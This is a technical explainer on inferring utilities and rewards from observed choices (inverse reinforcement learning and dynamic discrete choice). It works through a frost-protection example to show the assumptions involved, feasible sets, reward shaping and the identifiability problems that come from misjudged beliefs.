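# Learning utilities from observed choices: assuming known probabilities, a known causal model and a perfect expected-utility maximiser

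## What is assumed when utilities are learned from choices

Learning utilities from choices means that an observer infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Economists use such inferences to predict how people would respond to a tax that no government has tried, and computer scientists use them to give a robot or a program a goal that is hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

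An observer cannot tell what an agent wanted from its choice alone. A grower who lights heaters in an orchard on a mild evening may care a great deal about the crop, or may have misjudged the weather. To infer the agent's utilities, the observer has to assume something about what the agent believes and how it decides. The usual assumptions are that the observer knows the agent's probabilities and causal model, and that the agent maximises expected utility without error.

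### Expected utility and the frost example

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility when it takes the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* derives utilities from a person's preferences among three holiday destinations. The person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility must be 3/4. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff would make Bangkok's utility 4 and represent the same preferences. The zero and the unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary, and only the relative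 distances between utilities are informative.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences over lotteries obey a few principles, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. Their lotteries have stated odds, so an observer doesn't need to find out what the person believes, but outside the laboratory agents judge the odds for themselves. There is also disagreement about what a preference is. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, treats a preference as just a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, the observer needs a further assumption to connect the judgement with the act.

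Suppose a grower decides each evening whether to protect a crop from frost. The zero and unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely, so let a full, unprotected crop have a utility of 1 and a crop lost to frost a utility of 0. Protection always works and costs a share c of the crop's value, so a protected crop has a utility of 1 − c whatever the weather. Let p be the probability the grower assigns to frost. Leaving the crop unprotected then has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p. The grower protects when 1 − c is at least 1 − p, that is, when p is at least c.

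The observer wants to learn c, which covers fuel, lost sleep and anything else the grower minds about the job, so receipts alone are not enough to work it out. The observer can learn where c lies between 0 and 1 only from evenings when frost is uncertain, because every grower with a c in that range protects when frost is certain and none does when it is impossible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* makes this point for binary choices in general. One of its examples is the decision whether to convict a defendant on uncertain evidence, which reveals how the decision-maker weighs convicting innocent people against letting criminals go free.

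### Two ways to write down a decision problem

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for uncertain events, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for gains and losses. Each chance node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing into it, and each utility node has a table of utilities. An arrow from a chance node into a decision node means the agent sees how the event turned out before choosing. In the frost diagram, the chance nodes are the forecast and the frost. The forecast points to the decision, and the frost and the decision point to the utility node.

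No arrow runs from the decision to the frost, because heaters save the crop without changing the weather. Facts like this make up the agent's causal model, which is its understanding of which variables exist, which affect which, and what its actions change. The tables contain the perceived probabilities, which are the chances the agent believes in when it decides.

For repeated choice the standard form is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a) for taking an action in a state, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the state that comes next, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The reward function does the work of the utility function one step at a time, and the agent cares about the discounted sum. A policy is the rule, certain or random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value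 of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the most the agent can expect from s′ onwards.

The second term makes it harder for the observer to infer c. Suppose a grower with c = 0.2 has fuel for a single night and sees a 0.3 chance of frost tonight. Under the one-night rule, the grower would run the heaters. But if the grower thinks frost is almost certain tomorrow, it is better to save the fuel, and an observer who overlooked tomorrow would see the heaters off and conclude that c is above 0.3.

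### The forward and the backward problem

The forward problem is to derive an agent's choices from its beliefs and utilities. This requires a decision rule, which is the observer's assumption about how the agent turns beliefs and utilities into choices. Rawat and Rust write the forward problem as a function from the discount factor, the rewards and the transition probabilities to a policy. In the backward problem, the observer starts with the choices and two of the other three ingredients (beliefs, utilities and decision rule), and can work out the third, or at least narrow it down.

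Suppose the grower protects the crop one evening. If the observer knows that p was 0.3 and that the grower maximises exactly, then c is at most 0.3. If the observer instead knows that c is 0.2, they can infer that the grower put the chance of frost at 0.2 or more. An observer who knows both numbers can tell that a grower who leaves the heaters off did not maximise expected utility that evening. An observer who knows neither number learns from the decision to protect only that p is at least c, so the grower may think frost is likely and have expensive heaters, or think it unlikely and have cheap ones.

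Most of the literature infers utilities from choices, but where the utilities are obvious, researchers have inferred beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis servers. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can use the directions in which players serve to infer how they think each direction affects their chance of winning.

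Even when the beliefs and decision rule are given, the observed choices usually fit a range of utility functions. The feasible set contains every utility function that would make those choices optimal. After the one evening above, it contains every c up to 0.3. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would shrink the set to a single answer, up to harmless rescaling. That is unlikely without outside assumptions. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknown numbers in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while a complete record of the policy supplies ten.

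### The assumptions one by one

The first assumption is that the observer knows the agent's perceived probabilities. In the frost example, the observer must know what chance of frost the grower had in mind on each recorded evening, which a weather archive does not contain.

Knowing the grower's causal model is a separate assumption from knowing the grower's probabilities, although authors often conflate the two. An observer may know that the grower reads the forecast at six and trusts the heaters, but not what chance of frost the grower infers from the words "frost possible". Or the grower may announce a 0.3 chance of frost, but the observer cannot tell whether the grower believes that heaters work in wind. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) relies on this distinction. Its agents know the basic structure of their task but not its parameters,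 and the observer uses that shared structure to infer what they believe. The method was tested on simulated agents performing a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality.

The assumed decision rule is exact maximisation, which means the agent always picks an option with the highest expected utility and never picks a worse one by mistake or out of habit. This assumption is brittle because a single evening with the heaters off at p = 0.3 permanently rules out a c of 0.2, no matter how many other evenings support that value. Many later methods therefore assume a noisy maximiser, which picks better options more often, usually according to a formula called softmax.

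Learning utilities from choices usually relies on two further assumptions. The first is that utilities stay constant during the period of observation. If the grower protects on one evening and not on another that looks the same, then either the grower is an exact maximiser with fixed utilities who was indifferent between the two options, or something changed. The second is that the agent is not modelling the observer. A grower who knows that an insurer sets premiums by counting protected nights has a reason to light heaters that has nothing to do with frost. If the agent is also using a learning method to predict the observer, each side's prediction depends on the other's, and this regress may never end.

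A mismatch between any of these assumptions and the process that actually produced the choices is a misspecification.

### Known to the observer or correct about the world

None of this requires the agent's probabilities to be accurate, but the observer has to know what they are. Suppose the chance of frost on a certain kind of evening is 0.1 according to the records, the grower believes it is 0.3, and c is 0.2. The grower lights the heaters. An observer who knows the grower's belief correctly concludes that c is at most 0.3, but one who uses the 0.1 from the records wrongly concludes that c is at most 0.1.

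The same goes for the other two assumptions. If a grower wrongly thinks that sprinklers protect as well as heaters, an observer who knows of the mistake can infer the grower's utilities as easily as those of a better-informed neighbour. A grower who treats every chance below 0.1 as zero is not an exact maximiser, but an observer who knew this could allow for it and still learn something about c from evenings when the chance is 0.1 or higher.

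An agent's beliefs about the weather are harder to observe than the weather itself. Economists often get round this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's perceived probabilities equal the actual ones. The observer can then estimate the actual probabilities from data and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this "a strong identifying assumption". The observer now knows the agent's beliefs only if they are accurate, so, unlike in the general case, an agent who is wrong about the world makes the inferred utilities unreliable.

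### Where the assumptions were written down

Economists were the first to work backward from choices to utilities. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. He gave Rust about ten years of mileage and repair records, and Rust estimated the model on 104 buses. Among other things, Rust wanted to estimate the cost of lost goodwill when a bus breaks down, which accounting records don't show. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" of the usual exercise in operations research, where the analyst starts from an objective and derives the best replacement strategy.

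Rust treated exact maximisation as a null hypothesis to test. He thought this reasonable for Zurcher, who had more than 20 years' experience and an incentive to keep his job. The model uses the same transition probability for mileage to describe both Zurcher's beliefs and how the odometers really advanced, an assumption called rational expectations. The simplest version of the model failed because it implied that Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage, whereas the actual figures ran from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust could have supposed that Zurcher made random mistakes, but considered that inconsistent with a model of optimal behaviour. He instead assumed that Zurcher saw things about each bus that the records left out, so that Zurcher is still an exact maximiser and only looks erratic to someone with less information. This requires a further assumption about how the hidden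 information is distributed.

In computer science, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. Russell (1998) first posed it there in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which cites work by Rust and by the economist Thomas Sargent. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" in a Markov decision process. Their observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour, the agent's sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise take the dynamics of the system as given. Both formulations use a model of the environment to decide which actions were optimal for the agent. This only works if the agent believes the model too, so they also assume rational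 expectations, though they don't use the term.

A third line of work grew out of decision analysis, where the agent's own view of the world is easier to see in the set-up. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, worked with decision trees, in which every sequence of choices and events has its own branch. They reasoned that a rational agent's observed decision must have a higher expected utility than the alternatives, wrote each comparison as an inequality, and used a prior distribution over utility functions to choose among those that satisfied the inequalities. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, used influence diagrams instead. They also stated that if an agent maximises exactly and has stable utilities, a single utility function must account for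 everything it did. They thought this "rarely valid" in real decision problems. They warned that when it fails, the existing methods may find only a trivial utility function, such as one that gives every outcome the same number and so makes every choice optimal. Their own algorithms treat the inconsistencies as random deviations from a true utility function.

Two student reports from Aalborg University, in 2004 and 2005, extended the decision-tree method to influence diagrams. The second, *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), has the fullest list of assumptions in this group. It assumes that the agent tries to maximise expected utility. The agent may change its utilities over time, but it does not run a similar learning algorithm of its own, a condition taken from Chajewska and colleagues. The observer knows how the agent perceives the variables and their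 causal relations and hence, according to Hansen and colleagues, the probabilities. The observer can therefore draw the agent's whole influence diagram and fill in every table except the utilities.

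## Working out utilities when every assumption holds

When only the utilities are missing from the influence diagram, the observer can infer that each option the agent rejects has a lower expected utility than the option it chooses. Each comparison gives an inequality, and the agent's utilities must satisfy all of them.

### From choices to inequalities

Suppose protecting the crop is worth 1 − c to a grower, and doing nothing is worth 1 minus the perceived chance of frost. If the grower protects the crop when that chance is 0.3, c must be below 0.3. If the grower leaves the heaters off on another evening, when the chance is 0.2, doing nothing is worth 0.8, which must be more than 1 − c, so c is above 0.2. The two choices together show that c is between 0.2 and 0.3. Seeing the grower protect the crop when the chance is 0.5 would add nothing, because it only shows that c is below 0.5.

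Most problems have more than one unknown. Hansen and colleagues give every cell of every utility table its own unknown number between 0 and 1. An expected utility is a sum of these numbers weighted by the agent's probabilities, so each inequality is linear and divides the space of possible utilities along a flat boundary. The feasible set contains the utilities that satisfy every inequality. Hansen and colleagues make the inequalities strict because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number would otherwise always satisfy them. In the frost example, the values of 1 for a full crop and 0 for a lost one already exclude that function.

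When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the observer starts with the last one, because the value of an early choice depends on what the agent will do later. Suppose the heaters can run only if the grower has ordered fuel that morning, at an extra cost k. In the morning, the grower thinks the evening forecast is equally likely to put the chance of frost at 0.6 or at zero. The observer sees the grower order fuel, light the heaters when the forecast is 0.6 and leave them off when it is zero.

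The grower lights the heaters at 0.6, so c must be below 0.6. The observer then replaces the evening decision with a chance node that gives the observed choice a probability of 1, and moves back to the morning. The grower expects to heat on half of such days, so ordering fuel is worth 1 − k − c/2. Without fuel, the crop survives with a probability of 0.7. Since the grower orders fuel, k + c/2 must be less than 0.3.

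### When the observer has seen only part of the strategy

Suppose instead that the forecast was zero on every recorded evening. The observer has seen the grower order fuel, but not what the grower does at a forecast of 0.6. The observer can reasonably assume that the grower would take the better option, which is worth the larger of 1 − c and 0.4. But a maximum is not linear in the unknowns, so the inequalities become much harder to work with.

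The 2004 Aalborg report, which builds on work by Chajewska and colleagues, loosens the inequalities by replacing the unknown value with an upper bound for the option the agent took and a lower bound for the option it rejected. To get the upper bound, the observer gives each utility the largest weight it could have under any later choice, even if no single choice would produce all those weights together. At 0.6, lighting the heaters gives the protected crop a weight of 1, and leaving them off gives the full crop a weight of 0.4. The upper bound includes both, so it is (1 − c) + 0.4. The fuel inequality then loosens from k + c/2 < 0.3 to k + c/2 < 0.5.

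The loosened set always contains the agent's true utilities, but it also includes some that cannot explain the behaviour. A grower with c = 0.8 and k = 0.05 satisfies the new inequality, but would never light the heaters at 0.6 and so would have no reason to buy fuel. Hansen and colleagues developed two methods that instead use the observed decisions to fill in the missing ones. In their experiments, both learned faster and more accurately than the method with loosened inequalities.

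An observer can also be too strict about the gaps, by keeping only the utility functions that fit every possible way of filling them. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that an earlier definition of the feasible set for Markov decision processes does this. It requires every action to be optimal in every state where the agent's choice is unknown, and under reasonable conditions only trivial reward functions remain. In the frost example, an observer with no record of an evening at 0.6 would need a c that makes lighting the heaters and leaving them off equally good at 0.6. Only c = 0.6 does so, and the choice on the evening at 0.3 already rules it out. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) uses a less restrictive definition, which does not require the agent to have a policy in every state.

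### Choosing one point in the feasible set

An observer who needs a single answer has to choose one from the feasible set. Chajewska and colleagues used a prior distribution over utility functions to do this, and *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Lei, 2020) also conditions a prior on the inequalities. If fuel bills suggest that c is about 0.22, a prior based on them will give an answer close to 0.22.

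Hansen and colleagues describe a method that needs no prior. It picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible set, which linear programming can find. They reason that utilities admitted only because the inequalities were loosened probably lie near the set's boundaries, so a point far from the boundaries is safer. With a single unknown, the sphere is an interval, and its centre is c = 0.25.

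Ng and Russell suggested in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picking the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The result depends on how the observer combines the margins. In the frost example, the margin is 0.3 − c on the evening with protection and c − 0.2 on the evening without. These add up to 0.1 whatever c is, so maximising their sum doesn't narrow the range of c. Maximising the smaller of the two again gives c = 0.25.

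The choice matters most when the observer wants to predict or imitate the agent in a new setting, because reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour there. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some take any reward function from the feasible set, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others guard against the worst reward function in the set, which can be too cautious and is often hard to compute. The rest minimise the average loss under a prior. Lazzati and Metelli prefer this last approach but found a problem with the usual prior.

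That prior, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed, gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1, but this makes some policies much more likely than others. The same happens in the frost example if the only forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the observer treats every c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before seeing a single evening, the observer assumes a 70 percent chance that the grower never protects the crop. Lazzati and Metelli reweight the reward functions so that the prior favours no policy over another. They also derive a formula for the average reward function in a bounded part of the feasible set, and planning with that average gives the policy with the lowest average loss.

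### Why uncertain choices reveal more

Observing more evenings will narrow the range between 0.2 and 0.3 only if the perceived chance of frost on some of them falls inside it. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell work out how many decisions an observer needs to see. They consider an agent who decides whether to act, when only one of the two choices will turn out to be correct. They show that the four possible losses, one for each combination of choice and truth, reduce to a single number c. The agent acts when the probability that acting is correct is at least c, which is the same rule the grower follows. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A high c means that the doctor is especially reluctant to treat someone who isn't having one.

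The observer calculates the probability in each case and takes any c that separates the cases where the agent acted from those where it did not. To come within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d ε)

decisions, where d is roughly the density of cases near c. If the perceived chances of frost range evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1, and 369 evenings are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If they rarely fall near c and d is only 0.1, the observer needs ten times as many. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

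When every case is certain, d is 0 and no number of decisions is enough. Uncertainty helps, which was surprising because researchers extending inverse reinforcement learning to agents with incomplete information had found that uncertainty made an already ambiguous problem harder to solve.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the method to check for unfair treatment, for example by estimating a doctor's c separately for patients with and without insurance. They also extend it to agents who ignore some of the evidence. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the agent ignores, the required number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. All of this assumes that the agent and the observer both know the true probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rare in practice.

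### The condition for a Markov decision process

Ng and Russell wrote the same kind of inequality for repeated choice. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the agent takes a₁ in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for any other action a. The value V of always taking a₁ satisfies V = R + βP₁V, so V = (I − βP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

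The policy is optimal if switching to another action never leads to better states on average, which means that P₁V must be at least PₐV in every state. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − βP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is one linear inequality for each state and rejected action.

Suppose an orchard is either healthy or damaged. Heaters keep a healthy orchard healthy, and without them there is a 0.3 chance that frost damages it. A damaged orchard has a 0.5 chance of recovering whatever the grower does. If the grower always runs the heaters, the matrix condition reduces to R(healthy) ≥ R(damaged). The observer learns nothing about the cost of heating, because a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent it. To include that cost, the observer has to make the reward depend on the action too, and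 compare r(s, a) plus the discounted future value for each action.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formula that generates the whole feasible set for rewards of this kind. With a discount factor, it is

r(s, a) = v(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − A(s, a).

Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the value of being in that state. A(s, a) is zero for the actions the agent takes. For each rejected action, it is how much worse that action is than the one taken, which can be zero or any positive number.

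### What the choices leave undetermined

The zero and unit of the rewards are arbitrary, as for any utility function. The all-zero reward is also always feasible, because it makes every action optimal. Fixing the scale does not necessarily rule out solutions that fit any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward, but giving every state and action the same positive reward still fits any behaviour, and a computer solving the inequalities may return that solution.

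Reward shaping is a harder problem, because the reward functions it produces look perfectly sensible. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the rewards to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gains Φ for the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses Φ for the state it leaves. Each gain cancels the loss on the next step, so over the whole future only the first loss remains. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the ranking of the actions does not change.

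Suppose that a night of heating empties the fuel tank, and the supplier takes a day to refill it, so the heaters cannot run the next night. For grower A, heating lowers utility by 0.2, and an empty tank has no direct effect. For grower B, heating lowers utility by 0.1, and worry about the empty tank lowers it by 0.1/β the next evening. Discounted by one day, the worry amounts to 0.1, so heating lowers B's utility by the same total of 0.2. The two growers light their heaters on the same evenings, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of data from this orchard.

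Now suppose the supplier starts refilling tanks before the next evening. Heating no longer leads to an empty tank, so A protects the crop when the chance of frost is at least 0.2, and B when it is at least 0.1. An observer who had mistaken B for A would make a wrong prediction every evening that the chance was at least 0.1 but below 0.2. The shaping formula contains the transition probabilities P, so the two reward functions are guaranteed to produce the same policy only while those probabilities stay the same.

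There is an exception if the reward can also depend on the next state. In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that adding βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state, preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that for a fixed set of transition probabilities, an observer can always average such a reward over s′ to get one of the form r(s, a), but the average is correct only for those probabilities.

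How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an observer who wants to understand an agent needs its true preferences, but one who only wants to imitate it can use any inferred preferences that help with the imitation.

### What a softmax agent adds

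Cao and colleagues obtained sharper results by studying a noisy maximiser instead of an exact one. Their agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ is a known number that sets how random the choices are. An exact maximiser only shows which action is better, but the frequencies of a softmax agent's choices also show by how much. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward functions that produce a given policy π are exactly those of the form

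r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The term λ log π(a | s), which the observer can estimate from the choices, replaces the unknown −A(s, a) in the formula for an exact maximiser. Knowing λ also fixes the unit of the rewards. The function v is still free, so one number for each state remains undetermined even if the observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left in their version of the problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards in situations the agent never encounters.

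Watching more people in the same environment can narrow the feasible set, but it does not remove shaping, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Kim and colleagues study several imperfect demonstrators with the same true reward, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the optimum. The observer builds a feasible set for each person and keeps only the rewards that appear in every set. Suppose a neighbour with the same c never loses more than 0.02 by choosing badly, and protects the crop at 0.25. Then c is at most 0.27, so its range narrows from 0.2–0.3 to 0.2–0.27. Kim and colleagues also prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks the set if they spend enough time, relative to their stated limit, on actions nobody else has tried.

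### Using a reference action

One way to remove the remaining ambiguity is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state. Economists often set the reward for such a reference action to zero. If a₀ is the reference action, the formula from Cao and colleagues becomes

v(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) = r(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀ | s).

Everything on the right is known, so each state gives one linear equation and one unknown, v(s). Because β is less than 1, the equations have a single solution, which determines the rewards for all the other actions.

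The one-night frost example already has a reference action, because leaving the heaters off is worth 1 − p by construction. Suppose the observer assumes that this also holds on evenings when the tank is empty. Only grower A satisfies this assumption, so the observer concludes that heating costs 0.2. If the grower is B, the true figure is 0.1, and the observer cannot detect the mistake from the data. A reference action therefore gives a unique answer, but that answer can be wrong if the assumed reward is wrong.

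### Observing in more than one environment

With the supplier's faster deliveries, an observer could have told the two growers apart without any such assumption. Cao and colleagues proved this more generally. Suppose the observer sees softmax agents with the same reward function in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula for r(s, a) holds in both, with a different value function in each. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the reward and leaves a system of linear equations for the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the observed behaviour, up to an added constant.

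"Enough" here means that the only change to the rewards that shaping can produce in both environments is adding a constant. Environments that only just meet this condition are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to any number of agents, but also proves that identification can fail when the state includes variables the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A grower may enjoy mild evenings for their own sake, but no choice about the heaters makes a mild evening more likely, so we cannot infer that enjoyment from the grower's choices. This doesn't affect predictions about heating, but it would matter to someone measuring the grower's welfare.

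Some environments are also more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds, or simple mazes, that have the same true reward but different layouts. One layout leaves a strictly larger feasible set, and a reward function learned in that maze can fail in the other. A reward function learned in the more informative maze works in both.

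An observer who can choose the environments should therefore choose informative ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can set any transition probabilities can recover the reward as far as is theoretically possible, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. More often the observer has to pick from a fixed list of environments, and they proved that picking the most informative one at each step is then nearly optimal.

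In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) also work with a fixed list of environments. Their method first goes through every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly selects the one that should add the most information about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. They calculate that the loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. This suits a robotics laboratory, which can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

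## Setting the agent's probabilities

To find out what chance of frost the grower had in mind, the observer can count how often frost followed similar evenings, take the number from a forecast or an expert's model, or ask the grower. A wrong number often produces inequalities just as consistent as those from the right number, so the observer may not notice the mistake.

### Using the actual frequencies

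Under rational expectations, the observer sets p to the share of similar evenings in the records that ended in frost, so 30 out of 100 gives a p of 0.3. Rawat and Rust point out that, with enough data, this requires no assumption about the form of the probabilities. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, mention another advantage, that the model determines what agents believe. If a new reservoir halves the chance of frost, the observer can assume that the grower's p will halve too, and work out how often the heaters will run.

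The usual defence of rational expectations is that people learn from experience. Suppose the grower updates the perceived chance of frost after every evening:

new belief = (1 − δ) × old belief + δ × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if there was frost and 0 if there wasn't. If δ is 1/t on evening t, the belief is simply the share of evenings so far that ended in frost, and in a stable climate it converges to the true chance. If δ stays at 0.1, the belief never settles. A grower who correctly puts the chance at 0.2 will move to 0.28 after a frost and to 0.18 after an evening without one. On the other hand, a constant δ can help the grower adapt faster when the climate changes. Aguirregabiria and Jeon also describe Bayesian learners, who start with a list of possible probabilities and reweight them after each outcome. They reach the true one under mild conditions, but only if it was on the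 list.

Rational expectations are therefore most credible when an agent has faced the same problem many times and seen the result each time. Harold Zurcher, who replaced the bus engines in Madison, is a good candidate. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, notes that biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. One of his examples is the deregulation of the UK electricity market, which Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes studied. The generators' bids varied widely and changed often in the first year, fell into a much narrower range in the second, and were very stable after three years. Demand and costs had hardly changed, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the pattern to learning. An observer who inferred the generators' costs from the first year's bids, assuming that each firm knew how the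 others would bid, could have mistaken bad guesses for differences in cost.

One solution is to assume accurate beliefs only after agents have had time to learn. Huang, Ellickson and Lovett did this for the liquor market in Washington State, which the state privatised in 2012. They assumed that retailers had learned to set the best prices by 2016, and used that assumption to estimate the retailers' costs. They interpreted earlier departures from the best prices as a sign that retailers were still learning, and estimated that inexperienced sellers lost as much as 13 percent of their profits through these departures.

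Experience doesn't correct every mistake, because people stop trying things they expect to go badly. A commuter who gets stuck in traffic the first time they try a new road may never use it again, and so never find out that it is usually faster. If the first trip had gone unusually well, later trips would have corrected the impression. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the theory to people who only choose an option less often when they think it is worse, rather than avoiding it. An observer who assumed that the commuter knew the true travel times would conclude that the commuter disliked something else about the road.

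### Using a forecast or an expert's model

The frequency of frost in the records averages over evenings that look alike to the observer, whereas a forecast is about one evening. If the grower reads the forecast at six and has no other information, the forecast is a natural choice for p. It is less suitable if the grower knows the orchard lies in a hollow where cold air collects. Lacking such information also affects the observer's picture of the causal model.

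An expert's model can supply probabilities where there is no public forecast. In Laidlaw and Russell's example of the emergency doctor, the observer could use a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack. But a model that predicts heart attacks more accurately than the doctor does is not necessarily a better choice, because its probabilities differ from those the doctor acted on.

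### Methods that never estimate the probabilities

Researchers call some newer methods of inverse reinforcement learning model-free because they do not estimate transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust argue that these methods still assume rational expectations, which is an assumption about the agent's beliefs.

The value of an action includes the term β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), the discounted average value of the next state. A model-based method estimates P and then calculates this average. A model-free method instead averages over the next states in recorded transitions. Suppose frost damaged a healthy orchard on 30 of 100 nights without heaters. The model-free method counts the value of a damaged orchard 30 times and the value of a healthy one 70 times, which implicitly sets the probability of damage to 0.3. If the grower thought the probability was 0.6, the damaged orchard should have had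 twice the weight.

Model-free methods are attractive when beliefs are hard to describe. Rawat and Rust discuss work by Lee, Sudhir and Wang on people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each episode whether to continue. Researchers can easily record which chapter came next, but would struggle to write down a reader's probabilities for its text. Using the record instead assumes that readers anticipate the next chapter correctly on average. A reader who keeps paying because they wrongly expect the story to improve would appear to enjoy dull chapters.

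### How a wrong probability distorts the utilities

Suppose the grower turned the heaters on one evening when the forecast chance of frost was 0.3 and left them off on another when it was 0.2. Assuming the grower believed the forecast, the observer put c between 0.2 and 0.3. But the grower has doubled every forecast chance since the forecast missed a frost last spring, and so was acting on chances of 0.6 and 0.4. This means c is between 0.4 and 0.6. Observing more evenings won't correct the error, because it only brings the observer's estimate closer to half the true value.

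More generally, if the forecast chance is q and the grower believes it is kq, the heaters go on when q is at least c/k. The observer therefore reports c/k instead of c. If c is 0.5, losing the crop is as bad for the grower as paying for two nights of heating. With k = 2, the observer reports a c of 0.25, which makes the loss seem as bad as four nights of heating. An agent who overestimates a risk looks like one who strongly dislikes the outcome. (Some people also give too much weight to small chances that they have estimated correctly, but that is a matter of how they decide.)

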